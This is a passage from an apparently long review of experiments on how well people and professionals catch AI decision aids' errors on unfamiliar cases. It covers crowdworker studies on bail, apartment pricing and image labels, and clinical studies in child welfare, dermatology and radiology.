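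Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. In the first experiment, 301 people made 20 predictions on cases where people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly given the same answer. They then made ten more on cases where people had felt unsure. Nobody learned whether any prediction was right.

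Lu and Yin set the model's predictions by hand. In the first phase, the model agreed with the majority's answers on 40, 70 or 100 percent of the cases, depending on the group, but its accuracy was 70 percent in every group. In the second phase, all three groups saw the same cases and predictions. People in the 100 percent group switched to the model's answers significantly more often than people in the 40 percent group. They also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable. The effect on reliance appeared both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

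Simple agreement with the model is a fair measure of reliance in this design. Lu and Yin randomly assigned people to groups and gave every group the same cases in the second phase, so the groups' unaided answers should have matched the model's equally often. A comparison between familiar and shifted cases needs a baseline of unaided agreement because the cases themselves differ.

People in this experiment relied less on the model that was the better partner. The majority was wrong on six of the 20 confident cases, and the model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed least got all six right and made its own mistakes on cases that most people judged correctly. It was the better partner because either it or the majority was right on every case. An overseer who judges an aid by how often it agrees with them will tend to trust one that makes the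 same mistakes they do.

This changed when people knew the model's accuracy. In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin announced between the phases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of the earlier cases. Reliance then depended on the announced accuracy, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Under shift, knowing the accuracy could do harm as well as good, because a figure from familiar cases stays the same when the population changes. People who have that figure may pay less attention to disagreements that could be signs of lower accuracy.

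The third experiment varied how confident people felt when they disagreed with the model. Among people who had mostly agreed with it when they felt sure, confident disagreements reduced later reliance more than unsure ones did. Among people who had mostly agreed with it when they felt unsure, their confidence when disagreeing made no significant difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat confident disagreements as obvious mistakes by the model. This result is less secure than the others because the groups agreed with the model at different rates, and Lu and Yin dealt with that by dropping about a quarter of the participants after seeing the data.

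*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An AI that stays confident on cases unlike its training data could therefore discourage the careful reading that might expose its errors.

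### When to expect more overriding, and when less

These results suggest that people will override an aid more on shifted cases if they remain confident on those cases and the aid's mistakes look obvious to them. Both conditions hold when the aid labels a squirrel as a dog, as in Harris and colleagues' experiment. People can correct that label without knowing about distribution shift, because they can see that the animal is a squirrel.

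People are likely to override the AI in a smaller share of their disagreements with it if the shifted cases make them doubt themselves and the AI's errors are hard to see. A young defendant with an almost empty record could have this effect. The participant has little basis for a confident answer, so a wrong prediction does not look like an obvious mistake, and the participant relies on the AI because it seems certain. Chiang and Yin's finding fits this pattern, at least as Zhang and colleagues report it.

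If people can't tell shifted cases from familiar ones and feel equally sure about both, they should defer to the AI at about the same rate on each when they disagree with it. They may still override it more often on shifted cases, as in the invented table, because their own answers differ from the AI's more often. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' results are closest to this pattern, and the agreement data from the recidivism tasks do not rule it out.

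The order of cases probably matters too. In Lu and Yin's first experiment the model was right 70 percent of the time in both phases, so it was not a study of shift, but its sequence resembles that of a court that uses an aid on routine defendants for months before an unfamiliar group arrives. By then the overseer may have agreed with the aid on hundreds of confident judgments, and is likely to trust it on the first cases that seem unclear.

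An overseer who notices the aid's mistakes on some cases may also trust it less on others. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, disagreement with the model on one set of cases reduced people's reliance on it in a different set, including cases where the model was right. Someone who sees an aid make obvious errors about 19-year-olds might therefore start to overrule its correct predictions about 40-year-olds.

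This spillover would also affect experiments. Each of Liu and colleagues' participants judged both kinds of case, so an opinion formed on one kind could carry over to the other and make their behaviour on the two look more alike than it would in separate settings. Researchers could measure this by giving some participants only one kind of case, as DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did, and asking everyone how confident they are before the advice appears.

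## Testing whether explanations and training reveal the shift

People correct an AI's mistakes most readily when the mistakes are obvious, as when a model labels a squirrel "dog". Explaining how the model reached its prediction might help people notice less obvious mistakes, and training might teach them beforehand where the model goes wrong. Several experiments have tested these ideas, some without out-of-distribution cases, and most found little or no benefit.

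### What an explanation would have to show

An explanation helps with a shifted case only if it shows that the model is using a pattern that doesn't hold for that case. Most explanations show which features mattered to the prediction, and that can look the same whether or not the case is familiar. The bail model in Liu and colleagues' experiment multiplies each profile entry (x₁, x₂ and so on) by its weight (w₁, w₂ and so on) and adds up the results. If the right weights for young defendants are v₁, v₂ and so on, the model's score for a young defendant is off by (w₁ − v₁)x₁ + (w₂ − v₂)x₂ + …, and an overseer needs to know about this error.

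The coloured highlights in the experiment reflect only the model's weights (the w's). A 19-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same record therefore get the same colours on every entry except age, even though the model was trained on many people like the 40-year-old and nobody like the 19-year-old.

A user can still ask whether a highlighted pattern makes sense, as some of the 15 volunteers in the pilot study did. One wondered why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release, and expected the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be real, because people accused of serious crimes have more to lose and may restrain themselves.

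Asking whether a pattern is plausible is a poor test for shift, because people may reject true patterns that surprise them and accept generally sensible ones that are wrong for the case at hand. For example, "a clean record is a good sign" sounds reasonable at any age, even if a clean record is weaker evidence at 19.

To reveal the shift, an explanation would have to draw on something besides the weights. Liu and colleagues propose that future designs detect out-of-distribution cases and tell users how similar each case is to the training data. Even without explaining the prediction, a notice that the model has no data on defendants under 25 would give the user more information about the risk of error than any set of highlights.

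### Highlights and a what-if console

The interactive console in Liu and colleagues' experiment let participants try out changes to a profile or biography. It also listed the model's weights in a table and, for biographies, let participants choose how many words to highlight.

The researchers expected the console to make people more accurate and less likely to accept wrong predictions, but they found no significant difference between the console and highlights on either measure, for familiar or shifted cases, in any of the three tasks. In the bail task, the group that had the console throughout agreed with more of the AI's mistakes than any other group, on both kinds of case, though not significantly more than the group that had highlights throughout.

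People nevertheless thought the console helped. In both recidivism tasks, those who had it throughout were significantly more likely to call the live assistance useful than those who had only highlights (p < 0.001). There was no such difference for biographies. Participants in the interactive conditions took a median of 12 minutes instead of 7. An institution that chose between the two designs by asking its staff would probably pick the console, and its staff would then spend more time without making better decisions.

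The console shows what the model would predict if a defendant were older, but not whether either prediction is right. Someone who drags the age slider from 19 to 40 crosses the edge of the training data at 25, but the screen doesn't mark it. Users can find a fault this way only if they have their own idea of how the prediction should change. One pilot participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Others either ignored the console unless prompted or played with it for a long time.

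The exit survey for the recidivism tasks asked people to name the three features that most influenced their predictions. In the bail task, people who had used the console at any stage named age and offence type more often, and prior convictions less often, than people who had seen only highlights. In the COMPAS reoffending task, they named race and sex more often and the degree of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases.

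That worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey records only participants' stated reasons, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The groups also differed in their access to live predictions, which appeared in two of the three console groups but only one of the two highlight groups. Race was one of the three features most strongly correlated with the outcome in COMPAS, so participants could have paid some attention to it because they learned real patterns in the data, whether or not those patterns should be used.

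Age is a special case because it separated familiar from shifted defendants in both tasks, so an overseer who hopes to catch this model's errors should pay attention to it. The console may have drawn people's attention to age, but nobody had told them why it mattered, and they could just as easily have used it to apply a stereotype about young men.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

Showing people a model's internals can make them worse at catching its errors on unusual cases. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers, who estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

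The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and four of the five groups also saw a linear model's predicted price. The model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for two of these groups, and all eight facts for the other two. Only one group in each pair could see the model's weights. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched on nearly every apartment in the experiment, so differences between the groups come from how the model was presented.

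Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then priced ten ordinary apartments, followed by two unusual ones. The researchers invented the last one, apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price, almost as much as the entire floor area does.

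The model helped people on the ordinary apartments. The 2021 conference version of the paper gives average errors of $232,000 to $248,000 for the four groups with a model and $331,000 for the group without one. People would have done better if they had copied the model's predictions. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 when the weights were hidden. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people followed those of the eight-feature model with hidden weights.

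On apartment 12, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). The four groups' average prices ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced the same effect (p < 0.001).

In both experiments, people with a model priced Apartment 11, a real but unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, less accurately than people without one (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues did not find such a reversal. Seeing the model's weights made the errors larger. The researchers picked this apartment because the model overpriced it, so the result measures how much harm wrong advice does. It can't show whether the model would be harmful for unusual apartments in general, since it might price many of them well.

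#### Why seeing the weights made things worse

The researchers attribute this to information overload. People busy with a display full of numbers may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers also considered anchoring. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and that guess stayed on the screen. Those who could see the model's weights guessed higher for the odd apartments, which may have pulled their own prices up.

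In the third experiment, 999 people priced all 12 apartments before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and revised their prices. Showing the model's weights no longer significantly affected how well people corrected its errors. Looking closely at each apartment beforehand may have protected them. Seeing their own first price may also have protected them, because it replaced their guess about the model as a possible anchor.

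The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of its 800 participants saw a red message whenever an odd apartment appeared. The message said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less (p < 0.001), so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole cause. With the message, participants corrected the model more, and seeing the weights made no significant difference.

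This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. If too many numbers were the problem, eight weights should have been worse than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people caught the large errors. Seeing a simple, sensible rule may also make its output more convincing. A rule that raises the estimated price for more bathrooms and floor space sounds right, and it takes some thought to see that it would also raise the estimate for a third bathroom in a tiny one-bedroom apartment. The red message would help with that problem too.

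The weights did contain the clue, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they used the large weight on bathrooms to design the odd apartments. They had time to look for a way to make the model fail, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment after another. Visible weights may therefore help someone auditing a model before deployment more than someone using it case by case.

These experiments used only three unusual apartments, all with too many bathrooms, and the warning appeared only where the model was badly wrong. The fourth experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a warning about an unusual apartment that the model had priced correctly. Some might have made a good prediction worse.

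### Showing the training images behind a label

An explanation based on training examples is better suited to a shifted case because it shows what the model is comparing the case with. If nothing in the training data resembles the case, the examples should look like a poor match. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested several explanations of this kind in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*.

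The simplest classifier, kNN, finds the 20 training images most similar to a new photograph and gives it their most common label. It explains the label by showing the user up to five of those images. In one example, it labels an ibex as a parachute because the photograph's blue, cloudy sky resembles the sky in parachute photographs. Two other classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, take the 50 most similar images and rerank them by comparing small patches. Their explanations also include up to five training images, but with boxes around the five pairs of patches that matched best. If the boxes landed on sky, a user would see that the model had ignored the animal.

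About 60 people tested each type of explanation on each of two tasks, one using everyday images from ImageNet and one using photographs of 200 bird species. Each person saw 30 photographs with the AI's label and confidence, and said whether the label was right. Half of the labels were wrong by design. The table gives the results for birds as percentages. The baseline, ResNet-50, is a standard network that offered no explanation. The kNN figure for correct labels and the EMD-Corr figure for wrong labels are calculated from the other results.

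| What people saw with the label | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only (ResNet-50) | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 |
| Similar training images (kNN) | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| Images with matching patches (EMD-Corr) | 84.9 | 50.3 | 67.6 |
| Images with matching patches (CHM-Corr) | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 |

The boxes helped people reject wrong labels, whereas similar images without boxes tended to reassure them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because kNN picks images that resemble the photograph overall, whether or not the label is right. The patch-based explanations also included more varied images, which gave people more evidence against a wrong label.

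The classifiers made different mistakes on different photographs, so comparing rows of the table mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI. For a cleaner test, two other groups saw the same training images as the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr users, but without the boxes. The boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr, both significant differences. On ImageNet the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation did best, with 81.6 percent correct.

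The mix of correct and wrong labels affects which explanation looks best. CHM-Corr's users rejected 12 percentage points more of the wrong labels than ResNet-50's users, but also four points more of the correct ones. Half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, which favours scepticism. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates but the AI was right 85 percent of the time, roughly as these classifiers were on ordinary bird photographs, the ranking would change. People would judge 86.8 percent of the labels correctly with similar images, 82.6 percent with no explanation and 81.1 percent with CHM-Corr's patches. CHM-Corr's explanation improves accuracy over no explanation only when the AI is right less than about 76 percent of the time.

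This could make the patches a good choice for shifted cases, where the AI's accuracy is lower, but the experiment did not test that. The images that people judged all came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set and the ordinary test set for birds, so none were out of distribution. Nguyen and colleagues used four out-of-distribution collections, including sketches, artworks and photographs altered to fool a classifier, only to test the classifiers by themselves. The patch-based classifiers were 1.3 to 4.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on these collections.

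The "team accuracy" in the paper's title refers to a division of labour in which the AI labels the photographs it is confident about and people judge the rest. This beat the AI alone by an average of 2.1 points on ImageNet and 0.02 points on birds. Under shift, it would depend on the AI assigning low confidence to unfamiliar images, because an overconfident model would label some of the cases that most needed a person.

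### Preparing people beforehand

Researchers can also teach people about the model before they start, instead of explaining each prediction. Liu and colleagues tested this with two groups that trained with the AI and then worked alone. Participants studied five or six cases and took a quiz after each to check that they understood which features the model linked to which answer. In the recidivism tasks, however, they were not significantly more accurate than people without any help.

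The researchers had chosen these cases to represent the features that most affect the model's predictions, so the cases taught people how the model works but were not meant to show where it fails. Learning the model's rule could even make people worse at overseeing shifted cases. In a small trial before their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the two-feature model's weights began to make first estimates closer to its predictions, even before seeing its prediction for each apartment. They had apparently learned the rule, which helps when the rule is right but makes people more likely to repeat the model's mistakes when it is wrong.

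*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined another approach, teaching people about machine learning in general, and how it affects their reliance on a model. This knowledge can help under distribution shift, because someone who knows that models learn from past cases can ask which cases a particular model learned from. But a lesson on distribution shift doesn't tell a user that the bail model has no data on teenagers, and without that fact the user may become suspicious of every prediction or of none.

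#### A debugging exercise that did not work

He and colleagues tried to teach people to question a particular AI by having them look for its errors. Their 234 participants judged ten hotel reviews, before and after seeing an AI's prediction and highlights. The AI was right on eight of the ten. After an exercise with eight more reviews, participants judged another ten, and the AI was again right on eight of them.

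In the exercise, participants corrected the colours of the highlighted words and said whether the AI's prediction was right. They then saw whether it was, along with a list of the highlights they should have changed. Of the three groups that did this, one saw the reviews in random order, one from the AI's best work to its worst, and one from worst to best. A control group of 57 people judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases and got no feedback.

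He and colleagues expected the exercise to make people better at estimating the AI's accuracy and at knowing when to rely on it, but it did neither. Among those who did the exercise, accuracy dropped from 67 to 63 percent. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38 percent of the time before the exercise and 30 percent afterwards. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64 percent of the time before and 61 percent afterwards.

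The researchers' explanation is that people saw the AI's weaknesses early and then trusted it too little. The design of the exercise supports this, because the AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews, compared with two in ten elsewhere. The group that saw the AI's worst work first also reduced its use of good advice the most, from 43 to 29 percent. But people's estimates of the AI's accuracy hardly changed. They already underestimated it before the exercise, when they thought it was right on about 6.0 reviews in ten, and afterwards they put the figure at 5.9. The true figure was eight.

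The exercise may not have caused the decline. He and colleagues found no significant difference in the changes across all four groups, including the control group. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so some may just have been tired by the time they reached the second set of reviews.

More basically, the exercise gave people little chance to learn when the AI fails. The researchers chose at random which reviews would come with correct advice, so the AI's errors probably didn't follow a pattern participants could spot. The researchers made their own adjustments to produce the "right" colours, using written guidelines for detecting fake reviews. In one example, the feedback described "when" and "the" as usually suggesting a somewhat deceptive review in that context. Such feedback teaches people about the wording of fake reviews rather than how to recognise the AI's errors.

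Distribution shift could make such training easier, because the errors then cluster in a group that a trainer can describe. An exercise for the bail model could show people defendants of various ages, let them discover that the predictions are much less reliable below 25, and check whether they use this later. He and colleagues did not test anything like this, because all their reviews came from the same dataset. Their result is evidence against teaching people that an AI makes mistakes, but it provides little evidence about teaching them which cases it gets wrong.

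### What a sound test needs

Neither Liu and colleagues nor He and colleagues included a group that saw predictions without highlights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did have groups that saw only the model's predictions, which is why they could show that visible weights did harm. A study of whether explanations reveal a shift should use one model and one set of familiar and shifted cases, and assign people at random to at least five conditions:

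- no AI
- predictions alone
- predictions with the explanation
- predictions with a meaningless explanation that looks similar, such as random highlights
- predictions with a plain notice on cases that are outside the training data

The test includes a meaningless explanation because, according to work that Liu and colleagues cite, even random explanations may increase people's trust in an AI. It includes the plain notice as a baseline because there is no reason to build a console full of sliders if a single sentence works as well.

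The analysis should separate a better sense of when the AI is wrong from a general change in willingness to follow it. In a task with two possible answers, let Δa be the change that the explanation makes in agreement with correct predictions, and Δw the change in agreement with wrong ones. With p again standing for the AI's accuracy, the change in team accuracy is:

ΔT = p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δw

Suppose an explanation makes people less willing to follow the AI, lowering their agreement with its correct and wrong predictions by ten points each. Team accuracy falls by 3.7 points if the AI is right on 68.4 percent of cases, but rises by two points if the AI is right on 40 percent. The explanation would appear to work under severe shift, although it gave people no information about which cases were unusual. An explanation that does reveal the shift should lower agreement with wrong predictions clearly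 more than agreement with correct ones on shifted cases, and change little on familiar cases.

It would also help to ask people, for some of the cases, whether they think the model has seen many like it. If their answers are no better than guesses, the explanation has not revealed the shift, even if accuracy rose for another reason. If they recognise the shifted cases but still accept wrong predictions, the explanation has revealed the shift and something else is causing the errors, perhaps that people can't judge those cases any better than the model can.

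The test set should include many shifted cases that the AI gets right, so researchers can see whether warnings make people reject good advice. It should also mix shifted and familiar cases in random order. In the first three apartment experiments, the odd apartments always came last, after people had seen the model do well on ordinary ones.

Studies of training should also either include the AI's errors in practice cases at the rate participants will meet later or tell participants plainly that the rate will differ. Participants who have learned about one gap in the AI's training data should also face cases that are unusual in some other way, because an institution can warn its staff only about the gaps it has already found.

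## Judging whether the results carry over to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers. They had no training in the task, saw only what the model saw, and used the AI for less than an hour. Doctors, judges and social workers differ in all these ways, and their mistakes can harm people.

People who are more accurate without help have less to gain from good advice. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions from a standard benchmark. With AI support, accuracy rose by 17 percent among the least competent and 6 percent among the most competent. But skilled people also get more answers right on their own, so bad advice has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

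Professionals may also have information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor can examine the patient. Long experience with an aid could teach them where it fails, or it could get them used to following it. Fear of a mistake encourages care, but staff may override the aid less often if their institution makes them justify every override.

### A child-welfare tool that showed the wrong scores

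*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied professionals making real decisions with a faulty aid. Screeners on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marks a call as a "mandatory" investigation if it rates any child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or more. Screeners can close such a call only with a supervisor's approval.

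Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

The screeners had heard the call, and they could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. They had also been trained to make these decisions without a score. The tool didn't display its inputs, so the screeners couldn't see the false zeros there.

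Their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated 66 percent of all calls marked mandatory, but 57 percent of those the glitch had marked by mistake, so they overrode the wrong label 43 percent of the time even though each override needed approval. They did not clearly correct for scores that were too high, except among calls with the highest displayed scores.

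The gap between 60 and 30 percent doesn't prove that anyone noticed a wrong score. The underrated families had worse records, so a screener who never looked at the tool would also have investigated more of them. The study has no baseline of similar calls screened without the score, because nobody could reproduce the glitch on calls from before the tool's launch.

Better evidence comes from the calls that the tool should have marked mandatory. Screeners investigated these at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The low scores therefore seem to have done little harm. But the investigation rate for such calls rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent afterwards, which is puzzling. If screeners investigated the unmarked calls as often as the marked ones, the label can't explain the whole rise.

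A "correct" score here is only the one the model would have given with the right inputs, so the study doesn't measure team accuracy. Social workers' later decisions provide a partial check, but not for the calls that screeners closed. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15 percent of the others.

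The false zeros made the model's inputs unusual, but the families came from the county where it had always been used, and the screeners had the facts that the model lacked. These were therefore not out-of-distribution cases in the sense that matters for oversight. The study shows that professionals can use better information to make up for a model's errors, but not that they can recognise a kind of family that is new to the model. If a family had just moved from another state, for example, the county might have no records of it for either the screener or the tool to use.

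### Wrong advice on ordinary cases

Many medical studies test oversight by deliberately giving clinicians bad advice. This measures overreliance well, but it can't show whether clinicians recognise a shift, because the cases are ordinary. The only warning is that the advice looks wrong, whereas in a truly shifted case a clinician might also notice that the patient or image is unlike those the model learned from.

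In a randomised study published in JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, each clinician judged two patients without AI and then six with it, three with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

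The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations. Unaided accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table gives accuracy with the AI, calculated from that figure and the published changes.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7 | 63.9 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and this difference was not significant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Medical training was therefore not enough to make such clues useful, which fits the finding that explanations work poorly for lay users. But the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of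 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than the standard model raised it. If a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, clinicians who saw no explanations would be more accurate without AI once the second group exceeded about a fifth of patients. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third. These figures are rough because the gains and losses used to calculate them are uncertain.

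Because the bias was systematic, the AI's errors followed a pattern, as errors under a real distribution shift often do. A clinician could in principle have learned the pattern, but had only three biased cases to learn it from.

#### Skin cancer and the images left out

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested faulty advice meant to represent an AI working outside its training data. They first asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to choose among seven diagnoses for each image of a pigmented skin lesion, once alone and then again with help. Seeing the AI's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent.

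In a later test with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Participants gained a median of 9.5 points with normal advice but lost a median of 6.3 points with altered advice, and those at every level of experience were susceptible.

The altered images came from the usual benchmark, so participants had no distribution shift to recognise. The alteration may also have made the advice unusually persuasive. It was applied to images the AI had classified correctly, so it could give a wrong diagnosis the high probability originally assigned to the right one. In the first test, participants switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI gave that answer a much higher probability than theirs. A real model might be less confident on unfamiliar images, though many models are not.

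Tschandl and colleagues also had out-of-distribution images. In an earlier trial, 93 patients had photographed their own suspicious lesions. Some of the photographs were of poor quality, and others showed unpigmented or mucosal lesions, which were missing from the training data. The AI diagnosed 53.9 percent of the patients' images correctly, compared with 76.2 percent of the benchmark images. But the researchers left out the unpigmented and mucosal lesions when they tested people with the AI's advice. On the remaining pigmented lesions, the advice helped less experienced participants reach the experts' level. The experiment therefore doesn't show how dermatologists respond to AI advice on the photographs least like the training data.

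#### How much experience protects

Experience usually reduces the harm from wrong advice, but the size of the reduction varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent and 19.8 percent correctly. These gaps combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, so they overstate how much wrong advice lowered accuracy compared with reading alone.

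*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found no effect of false AI alarms on very experienced readers, who rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable both without the AI and when it falsely marked an aneurysm. Among inexperienced readers, the number fell from 19 of 30 to seven. The study tested false alarms rather than an unfamiliar population, and 30 readings per group could be too few to detect a modest effect on the experts.

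*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measured accuracy before and after people saw an AI's reading of an X-ray. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. By the break-even formula, the AI would have to be right on about 26 percent of cases to help the whole group and about 42 percent to help the students. The comparison groups cases only by whether the AI was right, so these thresholds could differ on out-of-distribution cases.

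Experts can also err by ignoring good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78 percent of them, but its assistance didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. Underweighting the AI would limit the harm if it got worse under shift, but it also makes radiologists less accurate than they could be on familiar cases.

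### When the patients are unfamiliar to the doctor

Professionals have gaps in their experience that may not match the model's. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed 364 images of 46 skin diseases to physicians in 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses, saw the AI's suggestion if it differed, and could then revise their answer.

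Without the AI, physicians were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The gap was seven points among primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients. The AI was about equally accurate on both, identifying the eight main diseases correctly in 58 percent of the images of dark skin and 56 percent of those of light skin. Groh and colleagues had trained it on a diverse set of images, so dark skin was not out of distribution for the AI, though it may have been for some of the doctors.

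The AI's suggestions raised accuracy on the main diseases from 27 to 36 percent for dermatologists and from 13 to 22 percent for primary-care doctors, counting only the leading diagnosis. But they widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues suggest that these doctors knew less about which diagnoses they could rule out on dark skin. A drop in team accuracy on one group of patients can therefore come entirely from the doctors, even when the AI is equally accurate for everyone.

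Wrong suggestions did little harm in this experiment. They lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by a non-significant 1.2 points, and physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2 percent of cases. This is encouraging, but the physicians were right only about a quarter of the time or less, so they had few correct answers to lose. They also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's and learned the correct diagnosis after every image.

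The situation is worse when the model and the doctor are weak on the same kinds of cases. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), a commentary, notes that public collections of skin images overrepresent lighter skin. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI-based skin-cancer device for primary care in 2024, it warned of limited data on how well the device detects cancer in darker skin.

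### New hospitals, scanners and operators

Recent medical studies often include an external test set of cases from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. These cases are closer to a real shift than altered advice, but the new hospital may have similar patients and the same scanners. The set therefore tests how well people oversee the AI under shift only if the AI does worse on it.

*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) pooled studies of AI working alone and found that it detected 94 percent of fractures in internal test sets and 85 percent in external ones, which use scans from new hospitals. It wrongly flagged patients without fractures about equally often in both. The two figures come from different studies, so the new hospitals may not explain the whole difference. If they do, the AI goes from missing 6 fractures in 100 to missing 15.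 Doctors may find these errors particularly hard to catch, because the AI marks nothing on the screen when it misses a fracture.

*SCAR-Net-assisted ultrasound diagnosis of postoperative scars and recurrent lesions in breast cancer* (2026) reports radiologists' AUC on a validation set and an external set. AUC here is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen recurrent cancer higher than a randomly chosen scar. With the AI's help, it rose from 0.810 to 0.939 on the validation set and from 0.824 to 0.942 on the external set. The radiologists found the two sets about equally hard, and almost all of the benefit carried over. However, if the AI was just as accurate on the external set, the radiologists had no additional AI errors to catch there.

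Results from external sets alone vary widely. In *Automated grading and diagnosis of sacroiliitis on CT images* (2026), a study of inflamed pelvic joints, the AI graded 85.4 percent of scans correctly. With its help, one radiologist improved from 86.2 to 93.1 percent and the other from 83.9 to 92.3 percent, so each team was more accurate than the radiologist or the AI alone. But the radiologists had first graded each scan without the AI, and a second look might have helped even without it.

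In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), three radiologists looked for a type of bowel obstruction on children's X-rays. The AI detected 81.7 percent of the obstructions. The radiologists detected 49.7 percent alone and 47.6 percent with the AI, so they must have rejected or overlooked many of its correct warnings. However, they correctly cleared 93.0 percent of healthy children with the AI, up from 77.1 percent alone. The average of the two rates rose from 63.4 percent alone to 70.3 percent with the AI, but the AI by itself averaged 81.7 percent. The main problem at this new site was that the radiologists relied on the AI too little.

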